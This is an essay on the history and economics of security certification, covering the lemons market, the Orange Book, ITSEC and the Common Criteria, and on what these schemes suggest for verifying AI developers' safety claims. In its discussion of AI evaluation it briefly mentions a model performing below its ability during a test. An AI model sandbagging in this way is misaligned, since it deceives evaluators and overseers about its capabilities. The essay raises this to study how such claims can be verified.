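# What decades of security certification teach about verifying AI developers' safety claims

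## How certification works and what AI developers claim

In security certification, outsiders check a computer product, or the company that makes it, against written requirements, and a recognised body then states publicly that the product or company meets them. Governments have run such schemes for computers since the 1980s, and the payment industry has built its own on a similar pattern. The schemes exist because buyers cannot see how secure a product is. Two firewalls (programs that filter the traffic entering a network) can have the same price and the same sales claims, even though one has a flaw that lets any competent attacker through.

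### The lemons market

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) analyzed this situation in the used-car market, where sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not. The computer scientist Ross Anderson applied the argument to security products in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). His example has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer about $2,000. No owner of a good car sells at that price, so only lemons come to market. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

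The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own model, where no cars are sold. Car quality, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so for every car there is a price that would suit both. But at a market price p, only owners whose cars have a quality of p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. Buyers would therefore overpay at any price, so nobody trades.

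Security markets have not collapsed in this way, though practitioners see bad products beating good ones. More than a hundred firewall products competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and in *A Security Market for Lemons*, Schneier (2007) recalled that the winners were the easiest to set up and use, not the most secure. This is an expert's recollection, not a measurement. Anderson and Moore likewise argue that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers earn nothing extra for strengthening their code. Professional buyers may do little better. In the textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson (2020) recalled an interbank committee on security standards where about four people in the room, one of them from IBM, knew what they were talking about.

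Akerlof listed several market remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee makes the seller bear the loss if the product is bad. Certification is weaker because it gives the buyer a third party's opinion but usually leaves the loss with the buyer. Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation* uses a condition from the economics of signalling: a certificate is informative only if good vendors can get it more cheaply than bad ones. Otherwise the vendors with the most to hide may be the keenest to buy it, which economists call adverse selection.

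### The life of a certificate

To certify a payment terminal, on which shop customers type their card PINs, someone must first define what "secure" means for such a device. Under the Common Criteria, the international standard behind most government schemes for certifying products, this definition is a protection profile, a reusable statement of threats, assumptions and requirements for a whole class of products. The profile for PIN terminals requires, among other things, that a terminal resist the addition of a hidden device that records PINs, for instance by detecting it with high probability. The vendor then writes a security target, which is the same kind of statement for one particular model, and specifies the target of evaluation, which is the exact product, version and configuration that the evaluators will examine.

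These documents limit the evaluation, because evaluators examine only the target and take the stated assumptions as given. One standard assumption in the Common Criteria catalogue is that people manage user roles securely, which Anderson's chapter interprets to mean that the developers and operators behave themselves.

The next party is the sponsor, who orders and pays for the evaluation. This is usually the vendor, which wants access to customers. NIAP (2023), the partnership that runs the US scheme, tells vendors that 31 nations recognise Common Criteria evaluations, so in many cases a company can have a product evaluated once and sell it around the world.

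The sponsor hires an evaluation laboratory, usually a private company. Its staff study the documents, test the product and send questions to the vendor, which answers them or makes changes. *Overview of ICT certification laboratories* (2018), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, compares this exchange to ping-pong. At the end, the laboratory submits a technical report with its verdict and reasons. The rigour behind a verdict varies, and the standards use different verbs for different levels of it. "Check" means to make a simple comparison, which requires no expertise, while "verify" means to review something rigorously and reach an independent judgement.

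Evaluators also have limited time. When Anderson and colleagues helped to evaluate a burglar alarm for small shops and houses, they had two person-weeks. According to Anderson's chapter, engineers at the US Food and Drug Administration spend about half a day on each medical device, reviewing paperwork because vendors do not hand over the device itself. Someone who knows only that a product passed cannot tell what kind of examination it went through.

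The laboratory's technical examination is called evaluation. A certifying body, typically a government agency, then reads the laboratory's report and decides whether to issue a certificate. This formal decision is called certification. ENISA notes that the Common Criteria require the certifying body to be independent of the laboratory.

A case involving British banks shows why the difference between "evaluated" and "certified" matters. The banks' trade association approved PIN terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated", and a shopkeeper could hardly have known that this didn't mean certified. A licensed laboratory had examined the terminals, but nobody had filed its report with GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for the British scheme. When researchers found the terminals easy to tamper with, GCHQ disclaimed responsibility, saying the devices had never been certified. Anderson and Fuloria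 report that the association kept both the results and the laboratory's name confidential, which shielded the laboratory from discipline.

An accreditor must also vouch for the laboratory. Each EU member state has a single national accreditation body, which judges laboratories against an international standard for competence. The certifying body usually also licenses them for security work. In the United States, the accreditor is part of NIST, the federal standards institute. Its assessors visit a laboratory before accrediting it, again during the first renewal year, and every two years after that. The laboratory pays for the visits. According to NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* page, each laboratory must also complete a commercial evaluation every year under NIAP's oversight, and NIAP assigns points for the problems it finds.

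The last role is the relying party, who acts on the certificate and bears the loss if it is wrong. For a PIN terminal, this could be the shop, the bank or the cardholder, all of whom may have had no say in the evaluation. The vendor pays the laboratory and the laboratory pays the accreditor, while the relying party pays, at most, for the finished product. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) call this a clear conflict of interest, since a vendor that picks its own laboratory will want a lenient one.

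Older schemes worked differently. In 1894, American insurers alarmed at the fire risk from electric light bulbs set up what became Underwriters' Laboratories. Insurers pay for fire damage, so they had a reason to want honest tests. But such laboratories now get much of their income from testing fees, so their incentives only partly favor honest testing.

The people who produce a certificate are seldom penalized if it turns out to be wrong. A laboratory can in principle lose its licence, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which one had. The Common Criteria contain nothing on liability. Murdoch and colleagues found that in payment fraud, the bank's customer frequently takes the blame. Banks have asked courts to treat certification as evidence that their systems work, often without disclosing the reports, which prevents customers from hiring an expert to find the reports' limits.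 Anderson's chapter calls third-party evaluation a "liability shield" for this reason.

Some evidence suggests that how well people protect a system depends on who bears the losses when it fails. Anderson's 2001 paper compares cash machine fraud in several countries. In the United States, the bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered widespread fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The countries differ in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it fits the general rule that security suffers when one party guards a system and another pays for its failure.

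### Products, organisations and the vendor's own word

International standards define certification to cover products, processes, systems and persons. A product certificate applies to a particular version in a particular configuration. A certificate for an organisation covers how a company works, such as who may see customers' data or what staff do after a break-in. A company can qualify for this certificate and still ship a faulty product, or make a sound product while being careless with customers' records.

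Both differ from self-attestation, in which a vendor declares that it meets the requirements and nobody outside checks. In Europe, a new model of car generally has to pass tests at an independent laboratory, whereas a toymaker puts the CE mark on its own toys to assert that they comply with the relevant standards. The toymaker's declaration takes away some of its excuses after an accident, but it gives a parent in the shop no evidence beyond the toymaker's word.

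### What AI developers claim

Most of what the public knows about the safety of advanced AI comes from developers' self-attestation. These claims matter more as developers sell AI agents, which are AI models given tools and permissions to act in computer systems as well as answer questions. For example, a chatbot can explain how to pay an invoice, but an agent with access to a company's mailbox and bank account can find the invoice and pay it, and could also pay a forged one by mistake.

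Developers make three kinds of safety claim about such systems. Some are about behaviour, such as "the agent stays within the task its user authorised." Others, such as "the agent cannot send a payment until a person approves it," are about safeguards meant to hold when the agent misbehaves or a user intends harm. The rest are about company practice, such as "we test every new model for dangerous capabilities before staff start using it." Security evaluators have dealt with similar claims of all three kinds. They can attack a safeguard to see whether it holds, as they do with the tamper detection in a PIN terminal. They can check a claim about practice through records and interviews, as in the audit of an organisation. Claims about behaviour are the hardest to fit into the old schemes, because they cover whatever the agent might do in situations that nobody has listed.

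Developers publish these claims in several kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model and describes its behaviour, its risks and the tests the developer ran. In a risk report, a company argues how much danger its models pose at a given time. In a safety framework, it sets out which capabilities it would regard as dangerous and what precautions it will take before going further. The word "evaluation" appears throughout these documents in a looser sense than in security certification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation behind it. A developer's test of its own model therefore counts, even if no outsider takes part and there are no agreed requirements to test against.

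Brundage and colleagues think it is useful but insufficient for outsiders to read a developer's documents and test its product. Published results rarely give the exact test conditions or enough information to judge whether the developer softened or withheld bad news. Companies use some systems only internally and offer less restricted versions of others only to selected customers, so the public can't test them. Some secrecy is justified: developers withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons, since those details could help that person. A model's outputs may also reveal little about how it produced them, especially if it performs below its ability during a test. Outsiders need the developer's permission for deeper access, and the few who get it mostly work under private contracts that leave the developer much influence over timing, scope and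 publication.

The lemons argument clearly applies here. Brundage and colleagues warn that a responsible developer spends more on safety than a less cautious one that can make similar claims. They argue this without measuring it, and several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and so have an interest in the remedy. Still, their reasoning fits well with what happened with firewalls.

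Akerlof's used-car model is too simple for AI in one respect, because his sellers know which cars are lemons, while AI developers, as Brundage and colleagues point out, have only a limited ability to understand the risks of what they build. Software vendors already had this problem. Anderson's 2001 paper describes a hypothetical program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing, on average, to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. A defender who tests for ten million hours would find about 10,000, which leaves only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (The paper gives 100,000 and 10%, which does not follow from its inputs, but the correction does not change the conclusion.) An evaluator therefore has to discover things the developer does not know, as well as obtain what it does know, and a clean result may only mean that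 the search was short.

Three features of security certification might help verify AI developers' safety claims. An independent laboratory could examine what the public cannot see, though the developer may well choose and pay the laboratory. A protection profile would hold competing agents to the same written requirements, but this helps a buyer only if the profile covers the threats that matter rather than the ones vendors can easily counter. Recertification would renew a certificate after time has passed or something has changed. Willis Ware's 1970 report on protecting classified information in shared computers called for it "periodically, as indicated by operational circumstances". Murdoch and colleagues observed that certificates for PIN terminals expire, but that by then the vendor has probably stopped making the terminal. Brundage and colleagues expect that some audit findings about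 AI systems could become misleading within days or weeks.

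## 1967 to 1999: Government evaluators and the Orange Book

In the 1960s the US military began to share large computers among many users. Its agencies had previously run classified jobs on machines in locked vaults, but on a shared machine the operating system might be all that separated a Top Secret file from a user with no clearance. In 1967 the Department of Defense asked a task force under Willis Ware, of the RAND Corporation, to study the problem. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), became known as the Ware Report. The task force concluded that existing technology could protect a shared system if every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal with protected lines, but not if uncleared users could connect from unguarded terminals over ordinary lines.

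### Certifying a system and keeping it certified

Ware's task force used "certification" for both the technical examination and the decision that followed. Design certification came before and during construction. The examiners were to list every piece of hardware and software on which a security function depended, work out how each could fail and how likely each failure was, and combine those probabilities into an estimate for the whole system. The task force admitted that it was almost impossible to identify every way a system might fail. Installation certification came before the system handled any classified work, and it also covered the communication lines, the physical protection and the office procedures around the machine.

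The task force strongly recommended that no one who helped design, build or maintain a system should certify its design. It also wanted outsiders to do some of the testing and, if the information was sensitive enough, to attempt unannounced break-ins.

Recertification was due at intervals during a system's life, after a malfunction, and after any maintenance or modification. Staff had to report every hardware or software change to the certifying authority. For a minor change, the report might be enough. If the certifier or the site's security officer thought a change could have affected the safeguards, some retesting was essential. After an extensive change, the retesting might come close to the full set of installation tests. The task force set no fixed interval because it expected officials to adjust the timing as they gained confidence in a system. It also counted a computer's automatic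 self-tests as a kind of recertification, on a scale of milliseconds.

All this required a body that could do the certifying, and none existed. The task force suggested the National Security Agency (NSA), among others, and warned that such a body would be hard to create quickly. The report was classified, so few people outside the government could act on its advice. A public edition, Ware's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1979), came out almost ten years later.

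### The reference monitor

The Air Force still wanted to put cleared and uncleared users on one machine, and in 1972 it convened a panel to plan the necessary research. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James P. Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's conclusions. (This Anderson was a consultant, not Ross Anderson.) The panel worried most about malicious users with legitimate accounts who write programs to get at other people's data.

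Its proposed defence was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user is allowed to do. A clerk's program might be able to read a file, for example, but not change it. The panel required three properties of such a mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked, so that no program can go around it.
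- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a partial reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

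These break-ins were the work of "tiger teams", groups of experts who attacked a system to expose its weaknesses. The panel thought tiger teams provided little assurance. No known team had yet failed to break in, but James P. Anderson wrote that if one did, the system's security would still be unknown, because the result depended so heavily on who was on the team. This was a reason to prefer examining a system's design to attacking the finished product, and the government's evaluators later spent much of their time on design.

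### From building secure systems to evaluating commercial ones

The Air Force first tried to have a secure system built. Project Guardian, which was to restructure the Multics time-sharing system around a reference monitor, lost its funding in 1976. Some senior Air Force officials had believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. In the late 1970s, Steve Walker of the Office of the Secretary of Defense changed the strategy so that the Defense Department would write criteria, commercial vendors would build products to meet them, and the government would evaluate the results. Lipner, in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), could not establish exactly what prompted the change, but found that vendors disliked it less than the idea of building to government specifications.

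The department set up a computer security centre at the NSA in 1981, later named the National Computer Security Center. Its staff disagreed about how to structure the criteria. One proposal would have let developers choose from a menu of requirements to suit each use. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, argued that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but cannot compare competing technical ideas, so they need a single ordered scale. Schell prevailed, according to *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* (2004), a memoir by Schaefer, the Center's former chief scientist.

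The Center published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria in August 1983, and people soon called it the Orange Book after its cover. It became a Department of Defense standard in 1985. Each of its evaluation classes kept the requirements of the class below and added more. The counts in the table are Lipner's and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | What it adds | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
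|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for products that fail every higher class | none listed |
| C1 | Users log in and can control who has access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Accountability for each individual, a log of security events, and no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels on data, and mandatory controls based on them | 28 |
| B2 | Mandatory controls extended throughout the system, a more disciplined structure, and a search for covert channels | 6 |
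| B3 | Evidence that the security core meets the reference monitor requirements | 5 |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design, verified against a mathematical model of the security policy | 4 |

The largest step was from C2 to B1. In the C classes access control is discretionary: the owner of a file decides who may read it. B1 added mandatory control, under which the system compares the label on the file with the user's clearance, and the owner cannot override the result. The system also stops a program that is handling Secret data from writing it where someone with a lower clearance could read it. From B2 upwards, evaluators had to look for covert channels, which are indirect ways around such rules. For instance, one program might fill and empty a disk in a pattern that another program reads from the amount of free space.

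The Center's staff called B1 "training wheels". They expected vendors to get existing products rated C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that the military really wanted.

### How an evaluation ran and who paid

A vendor first submitted a proposal to the National Computer Security Center. The Center's guide for vendors, *Trusted Product Evaluation* (1988), asked for market projections as well as a technical description, because the Center had limited staff and weighed each product's usefulness to the government. Evaluators then studied the design, mostly on paper, and gave the product a candidate rating. A Technical Review Board checked that they were applying the Orange Book consistently. The evaluators next analyzed the finished product in detail and tested it hands-on, attempting break-ins where the class required them. Finally, the Center published a report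 and added the product to its Evaluated Products List, and this entry served as the certificate.

According to the guide, a rating applied only to the specific hardware and software listed, and the testing could not guarantee that a product had no flaws. A rating also did not authorise use of the product for classified work, because officials still had to approve each installation.

The government did not charge vendors for evaluations, but vendors paid for their own specialist staff, the documents the evaluators wanted, and any delay. The evaluators worked for the government or for research centres it funded, and the Department of Defense would itself rely on their ratings, so they had no reason to please a vendor, unlike the commercial laboratories that Murdoch and colleagues criticised. But they had little reason to hurry, or to ask whether a further demand was worth the cost.

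### How the requirements grew

IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to files on mainframes, was one of the first products evaluated. The 1982 draft of the Orange Book had named it as an example of a product that would reach C2, but in 1984 it received C1, a rating no other product ever got. Accounts differ on why. Lipner found no official explanation but recalls discussion of leftover data. IBM's engineers thought that keeping deleted data out of new files would slow the system too much, but a competing product, ACF2, kept it out and earned C2. Schaefer, who presented IBM with the certificate, writes that RACF missed C2 because customers could switch off its audit log to improve performance. In Lipner's account, a careful reader of the final text could have predicted the result, but vendors had based their expectations on the draft's examples, which the Center removed before publication.

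Other disputes were harder to foresee. The Orange Book was written by people who had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary that the people applying it did not. C2 required access controls on "named objects", such as files. Evaluators asked questions such as whether these objects included the channels through which running programs exchange messages, and whether the login and audit rules applied to operators in the machine room who could touch the disks. The book's writers often disagreed with one another about the answers.

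In 1985 the evaluators opened an online forum where they and the vendors could discuss what the criteria meant, and by 2000 it held more than 2,500 entries. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The Center treated its formal interpretations as a kind of case law, and a ruling could take from weeks to years. Schaefer recalls that the rulings always seemed to add requirements rather than just clarify existing ones, which people at the Center called "criteria creep". A vendor's former employee told Lipner that evaluators had once insisted on isolating the security software of a computer used only for administration, even though no untrusted user or program could reach it.

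Documentation grew in the same way. For C2 and B1, the Orange Book required two manuals, test documents and a short account of the design. By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted much fuller design documents, arguing that they could not otherwise understand a product well enough to judge it. The 1988 guide told vendors to supply enough evidence for a team unfamiliar with the product to reach the right conclusion from the evidence alone. About ten years later, the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation Program Procedures* specified four summary documents, including one explaining how the product met each Orange Book requirement. Vendors added staff or hired contractors to write design documents for the evaluators, while their own developers built the products without using those documents.

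The evaluators had reason to ask for documents written for them. Commercial documentation was often incomplete or out of date, and nobody can assess a large operating system by trying out its features. The Center also struggled to recruit experienced people, most of whom preferred to build their own systems, so it relied heavily on recent graduates, who needed the documents more than a veteran would have. Still, a document written only for an evaluator is weak evidence about the product, because nothing forces it to match the product. Schaefer also reports that some vendors abandoned products because the hardware had become obsolete before the evaluation was over, and he blames the slow process for driving vendors out of the field.

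### Few products, mostly in the lower classes

By 1990, seven years after the Orange Book was published, the Center had completed 20 evaluations. Twelve were at C2, and three products had reached B1. Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, which began as a secure communications processor, were the only general-purpose operating systems to have reached B2 or higher.

Lipner attributes the shortage of top-rated systems mainly to a lack of buyers. Digital Equipment, the last major vendor with a high-security system under evaluation, cancelled it in 1990 because the market was too small. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls, and even military users struggled with them. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with a military message system, strict mandatory rules proved almost unusable for email at several levels of classification. Exceptions for trusted programs made such systems workable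 but undermined the mathematical model that was supposed to prove the systems secure.

Procurement rules could also keep the government from requiring a B2 operating system. When the Air Force tried to require one, a procurement officer refused on the grounds that the requirement was anticompetitive, because Multics was the only B2 system on the list. A vendor considering building a second one therefore could not count on the government to require it.

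The Center then turned to promoting a lower rating, C2. A national policy of July 1987 required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the Center promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". The Center completed two to four evaluations a year from 1984 to 1991, six in 1992, five in 1993, 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995, then four, six and three in the next three years. Lipner thinks the policy worked, more or less by default, because most vendors put their standard operating systems through C2 and an agency could hardly buy one that had not been evaluated. The peak came two years after the deadline, which is plausible given how long evaluations took, but the counts alone are not enough to separate the policy's effect from that of other changes in the market.

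Of the 76 evaluations completed by 1998, 60 were at C2 or B1. Vendors started no new systems for B2 or above after the change of emphasis, and several later evaluations at those levels covered new versions of SCOMP and one other product. The government's buying power was enough to get vendors to submit products they were already selling, but not to make them build different ones.

### Keeping a rating current

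Because a rating covered one version and evaluations were slow, the rated version of a product was often several releases behind the one on sale. In response, the Center introduced the Ratings Maintenance Phase, an early form of recertification that let a vendor carry a rating over to a new version without a complete re-evaluation.

The vendor trained some of its own staff as security analysts, who examined each change to the product as developers made it. For C2 and B1 products, the vendor then presented the security-relevant changes to the Center's Technical Review Board. If the board was satisfied and NSA management agreed, the Center applied the old rating to the new version and updated its list. To get a higher rating, the vendor still needed a full evaluation. In 1988 the Center allowed vendors to carry ratings forward this way only for C1 to B1, and Schaefer recalls that staff could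 not agree on how to extend the process to B2 and above.

By the late 1990s, ratings maintenance was mandatory for every product in the programme. Vendors had to submit a maintenance plan before the evaluation began, and evaluators visited to check whether the company followed it. According to the National Computer Security Center's procedures, the board reviewed the changes that were relevant to security. The vendor's analyst sorted the changes, so one that looked harmless but created a vulnerability might never reach the board. Ware's task force had wanted staff to report every change to the certifier, who could then order new tests. The Center gave up some of that independent oversight to keep pace with commercial releases.

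Windows NT shows how narrow a rating could be. Microsoft obtained a C2 rating for Windows NT 3.5 in 1995, but only on a computer with no network connection. Windows NT did not receive a C2 rating for a networked configuration until 1999, with version 4.0. The 1995 rating was accurate for the machine the evaluators had examined, but an office that ran NT on a network could learn very little from it about attacks arriving over that network.

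Schaefer points out that Windows NT regularly needed security patches despite its rating. Customers had to choose between running the exact version that the evaluators had rated and fixing known security holes.

### The legacy

Lipner, who reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later led Microsoft's programme for developing secure software, concludes that its drawbacks appear to outweigh its benefits. If the aim was to produce many highly secure systems with mandatory controls, it is hard to call the result anything but a failure. Researchers and vendors spent years on formal models, excessive documentation and features that customers never used. When independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products proved no more resistant to attack than others. In 2014 the US scheme dropped broad evaluations of operating systems because it had decided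 they added too little security for their cost.

The best argument that evaluation brought lasting gains is about basic security features. Most major vendors sought C2 for their operating systems, and the controls it required, such as individual logins, file permissions and audit logs, are now common. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. There is some reason to think so, since RACF, ACF2 and a third similar add-on were already on sale while the Center was still drafting its criteria. A government requirement may have spread these features faster and made them standard, but the counts of evaluations cannot show how much difference it made.

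Schaefer is more favourable, and credits the Orange Book with promoting research that vendors would not have undertaken without a published standard. Schaefer still prefers its fixed classes to the protection profiles of the Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book in 1999, and expects buyers to struggle to compare products rated against many slightly different documents. Yet Schaefer's recollections suggest that buyers had trouble even with a single scale. Many contracts required A1 for systems whose users nearly all had the necessary clearances, although B1 would have been enough, and at least one required A2, a class that had appeared only in the drafts.

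## 1990 to 2005: Private laboratories and the Common Criteria

While American evaluators were applying the Orange Book, European governments wrote their own criteria. Britain had one set for government use and had proposed another for commercial products, Germany published its first in 1989, and France was working on its own. A vendor that wanted to sell in all three countries faced three evaluations. In June 1991 these countries and the Netherlands issued joint criteria, known as ITSEC, which Britain's Department of Trade and Industry published in London as *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991). The four governments noted that industry did not want different criteria in different countries, and hoped eventually to recognise one another's results.

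### The vendor orders the evaluation

Under the Orange Book, the US government had chosen and evaluated products itself. ITSEC allowed anyone who could supply the technical information to sponsor an evaluation, and expected that a product's sponsor would usually be its manufacturer or vendor. The sponsor also wrote the security target, so it chose the threats the product should counter, the security functions that would counter them and the rigor of the examination. National bodies issued the certificates, but except at the highest levels, licensed private laboratories did the evaluations, and the vendor chose and paid the laboratory.

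Ross Anderson explains the governments' motives in *System Evaluation and Assurance* (2008), a chapter from an earlier edition of the same textbook. They wanted to save public money, have laboratories compete for the work, and speed up evaluations, which could take two or three years under the Orange Book. They also wanted to help European defence contractors, whose American rivals had a larger home market and could spread their costs over more sales.

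Anderson calls the change "pernicious", because vendors could now look for a lenient laboratory. Governments could have avoided this problem by hiring the private evaluators themselves. American agencies did so for nuclear weapons systems, and later for crewed space flight, under the name independent verification and validation. The agency hired a competitor of the company that had built the system, and paid the competitor according to the number of bugs it found. ITSEC's designers borrowed the idea of contracting the work out, but let vendors hire their own evaluators.

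An Orange Book class specified both a set of features and a degree of rigour, which suited military operating systems but not, for example, a firewall that had no use for classification labels. ITSEC also separated the two, so the sponsor could pick any security functions and then one of six levels, E1 to E6, for how much confidence the evaluation should give that they had been built correctly. (E0 meant inadequate confidence.) Evaluators separately rated the mechanisms' resistance to direct attack as basic, medium or high.

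Above E1, the evaluators mainly checked the sponsor's tests and analysis. They ran further tests only to audit those results, fill gaps and investigate vulnerabilities. The Department of Trade and Industry text compares evaluators to financial auditors, who use a company's internal records but must stay independent and questioning. The comparison is fair, but it also extends to incentives, because sponsors paid their evaluators just as companies pay their auditors.

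### One standard and mutual recognition

Vendors still needed separate evaluations for the United States, Canada and Europe. Defence budgets were shrinking after the Cold War, and governments had become less willing to run parallel schemes. The United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands agreed to replace their criteria with a single standard, the Common Criteria, and did most of the work in 1994 and 1995. They issued version 2.0 in May 1998, and a mutual recognition arrangement followed. The next version, Common Criteria (1999), matched a new international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. The countries adopted the European model, in which vendors paid private laboratories for all but the highest levels of evaluation.

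In the United States the certifying body was NIAP, which the NSA and NIST formed in 1997. Some countries joined the arrangement only to accept certificates, not to issue them. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 22 member countries and 247 evaluated products in February 2006.

Recognition covered only the lower four of the standard's seven levels of rigour, and any country could refuse a certificate by citing national security. *Common Criteria Evaluations*, Young's undated lecture slides from the University of Texas, adds that in the United States only the NSA tested products above the fourth level, and that US agencies would not accept another country's certificate for those products. Governments were evidently willing to rely on each other's private laboratories for ordinary commercial products, but not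 for the products that mattered most to them.

### The two catalogues

A protection profile or security target draws on two catalogues of standard requirements. One covers functional requirements, which describe what the product must do. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists eleven classes of them, including user authentication, audit logs and cryptographic support. The standard wording lets buyers compare products of the same kind and doesn't prescribe any particular technology.

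Assurance requirements describe the evidence needed to show that the product does these things. They cover the design documents, the user guidance, the developer's working practices, the tests and the search for vulnerabilities. A single requirement usually has several parts. For security at the developer's site, for example, the developer has to produce a document, the document has to describe the physical, procedural and personnel measures that protect the design, and the evaluators have to confirm that staff apply them.

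### A small protection profile

Suppose several companies sell keypads that let staff log in to a stock database. A user types a name and a PIN, and the keypad opens a session if the two match. A much-shortened profile for these keypads might make two assumptions:

- The keypad stands at a guarded counter, where nobody could open its case unnoticed.
- Users pick their PINs at random and tell nobody.

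It might then list two threats and link each one to an objective and to requirements that meet the objective.

| Threat | Objective for the keypad | Functional requirements | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without an account tries PINs until one works | Make guessing too slow to be worthwhile | Reject PINs shorter than six digits; after five wrong PINs, refuse all entries for 15 minutes | An attacker gets about 20 guesses an hour, so trying all million six-digit PINs would take nearly six years |
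| Someone uses a session that another person left open | End unattended sessions | After two minutes without a key press, close the session and ask for the PIN again | An open session is available to a passer-by for two minutes at most |

In the rationale column, a profile's author has to show that the requirements are enough. The same lockout would not be enough with four-digit PINs, because an attacker could try all 10,000 in about three weeks. The author also has to show that each objective is needed. An objective to encrypt the keypad's cable, for example, would have to counter a threat or carry out a company policy. A full profile would also restate the assumptions as objectives for the keypad's surroundings, to make clear that the buyer has to achieve them.

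Finally, the profile sets the level of rigour for the evaluation. At the second level, EAL2, a vendor would give the laboratory a basic description of the design and its own test results. The laboratory would repeat some of the tests and then attack the keypad with modest resources.

The table omits an obvious attack, in which someone unscrews the case and reads the stored PINs from the memory chip. The first assumption rules this out, so the laboratory has no reason to try it. Without that assumption, the profile would need a third threat, an objective to resist or detect opening, and a requirement such as a sensor that erases the PINs. The laboratory would have to attack the case, and the same keypad that passed under the original profile might fail.

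The second assumption makes the test easier in the same way. The figure of nearly six years holds only if PINs are random. An attacker who starts with the owner's birthday might succeed within the first five guesses, but the profile assumes that users do not choose birthdays.

Some assumptions are necessary, because a vendor cannot know where every customer will install a product, and a laboratory that assumed nothing would never finish. But the evaluation does not cover the customer's premises. ITSEC had already left it to the buyer to make sure that the assumptions fitted the real surroundings. The keypad would have the same certificate beside a warehouse's unwatched back door as in a shop with a guard. Sun and colleagues give the example of an assumption that nobody will connect the product to an insecure network. In a real profile, that assumption could exclude from the evaluation every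 attack that arrives over the internet.

### Seven levels of rigour

The evaluation assurance levels, or EALs, are ready-made packages of assurance requirements. The table follows the current edition, Common Criteria (2022). Its last column gives the attack potential that a product must withstand. Attack potential is a score for the time, skill, knowledge and equipment an attack requires.

| Level | Official description | Main additions | Attack potential |
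|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests against the specification, and a search of public sources for known weaknesses; the developer need not help | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | A basic design description and the developer's test results, some of which the laboratory repeats | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage, and controls on the place where the product is developed | Basic |
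| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A more detailed design, and access to source code or its hardware equivalent | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a more precise notation, and a better-structured product | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies | High |
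| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal proof linking parts of the design, and repetition of all the developer's tests | High |

From EAL2 upwards, evaluators study the product's design and guidance for possible weaknesses, then try to exploit them. They score each attack by the expertise, time and equipment it needs, so one that an amateur could carry out in an afternoon gets a low score. A product can therefore pass at EAL4 with a weakness the evaluators know about, provided that exploiting it would take more than an enhanced-basic attacker could manage.

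Vendors rarely went beyond EAL4. The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economically feasible for an existing product line. A vendor can add individual requirements from higher levels, and often advertises the result as "EAL4+".

The EAL number measures how rigorously a product was examined, not how secure it is. *System Evaluation and Assurance* compares three profiles that all specified EAL4+. A German profile for the cards that doctors and nurses use to log in to hospital computers covered physical tampering, power analysis (working out a chip's secrets from its electricity use) and abuse of the card's functions in detail, and matched protections to each. A smartcard industry profile dealt largely with keeping the chip's design secret, although most real attacks did not require knowing it. The third profile, for cash machines, contained no security policy and missed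 many problems that experts had already documented when it was written in 1999. It relied on the developer to document vulnerabilities.

A laboratory could check that a profile was complete, consistent and technically sound, but the Criteria did not require evidence that the profile matched the real world. Anderson therefore advises buyers to ask first which profile a product was evaluated against. The Criteria also excluded the strength of cryptographic algorithms and the administrative procedures around a product, and in practice they barely covered whether people could use the product correctly. As with Orange Book ratings, a certificate for one version did not cover later security patches.

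### What an evaluation cost

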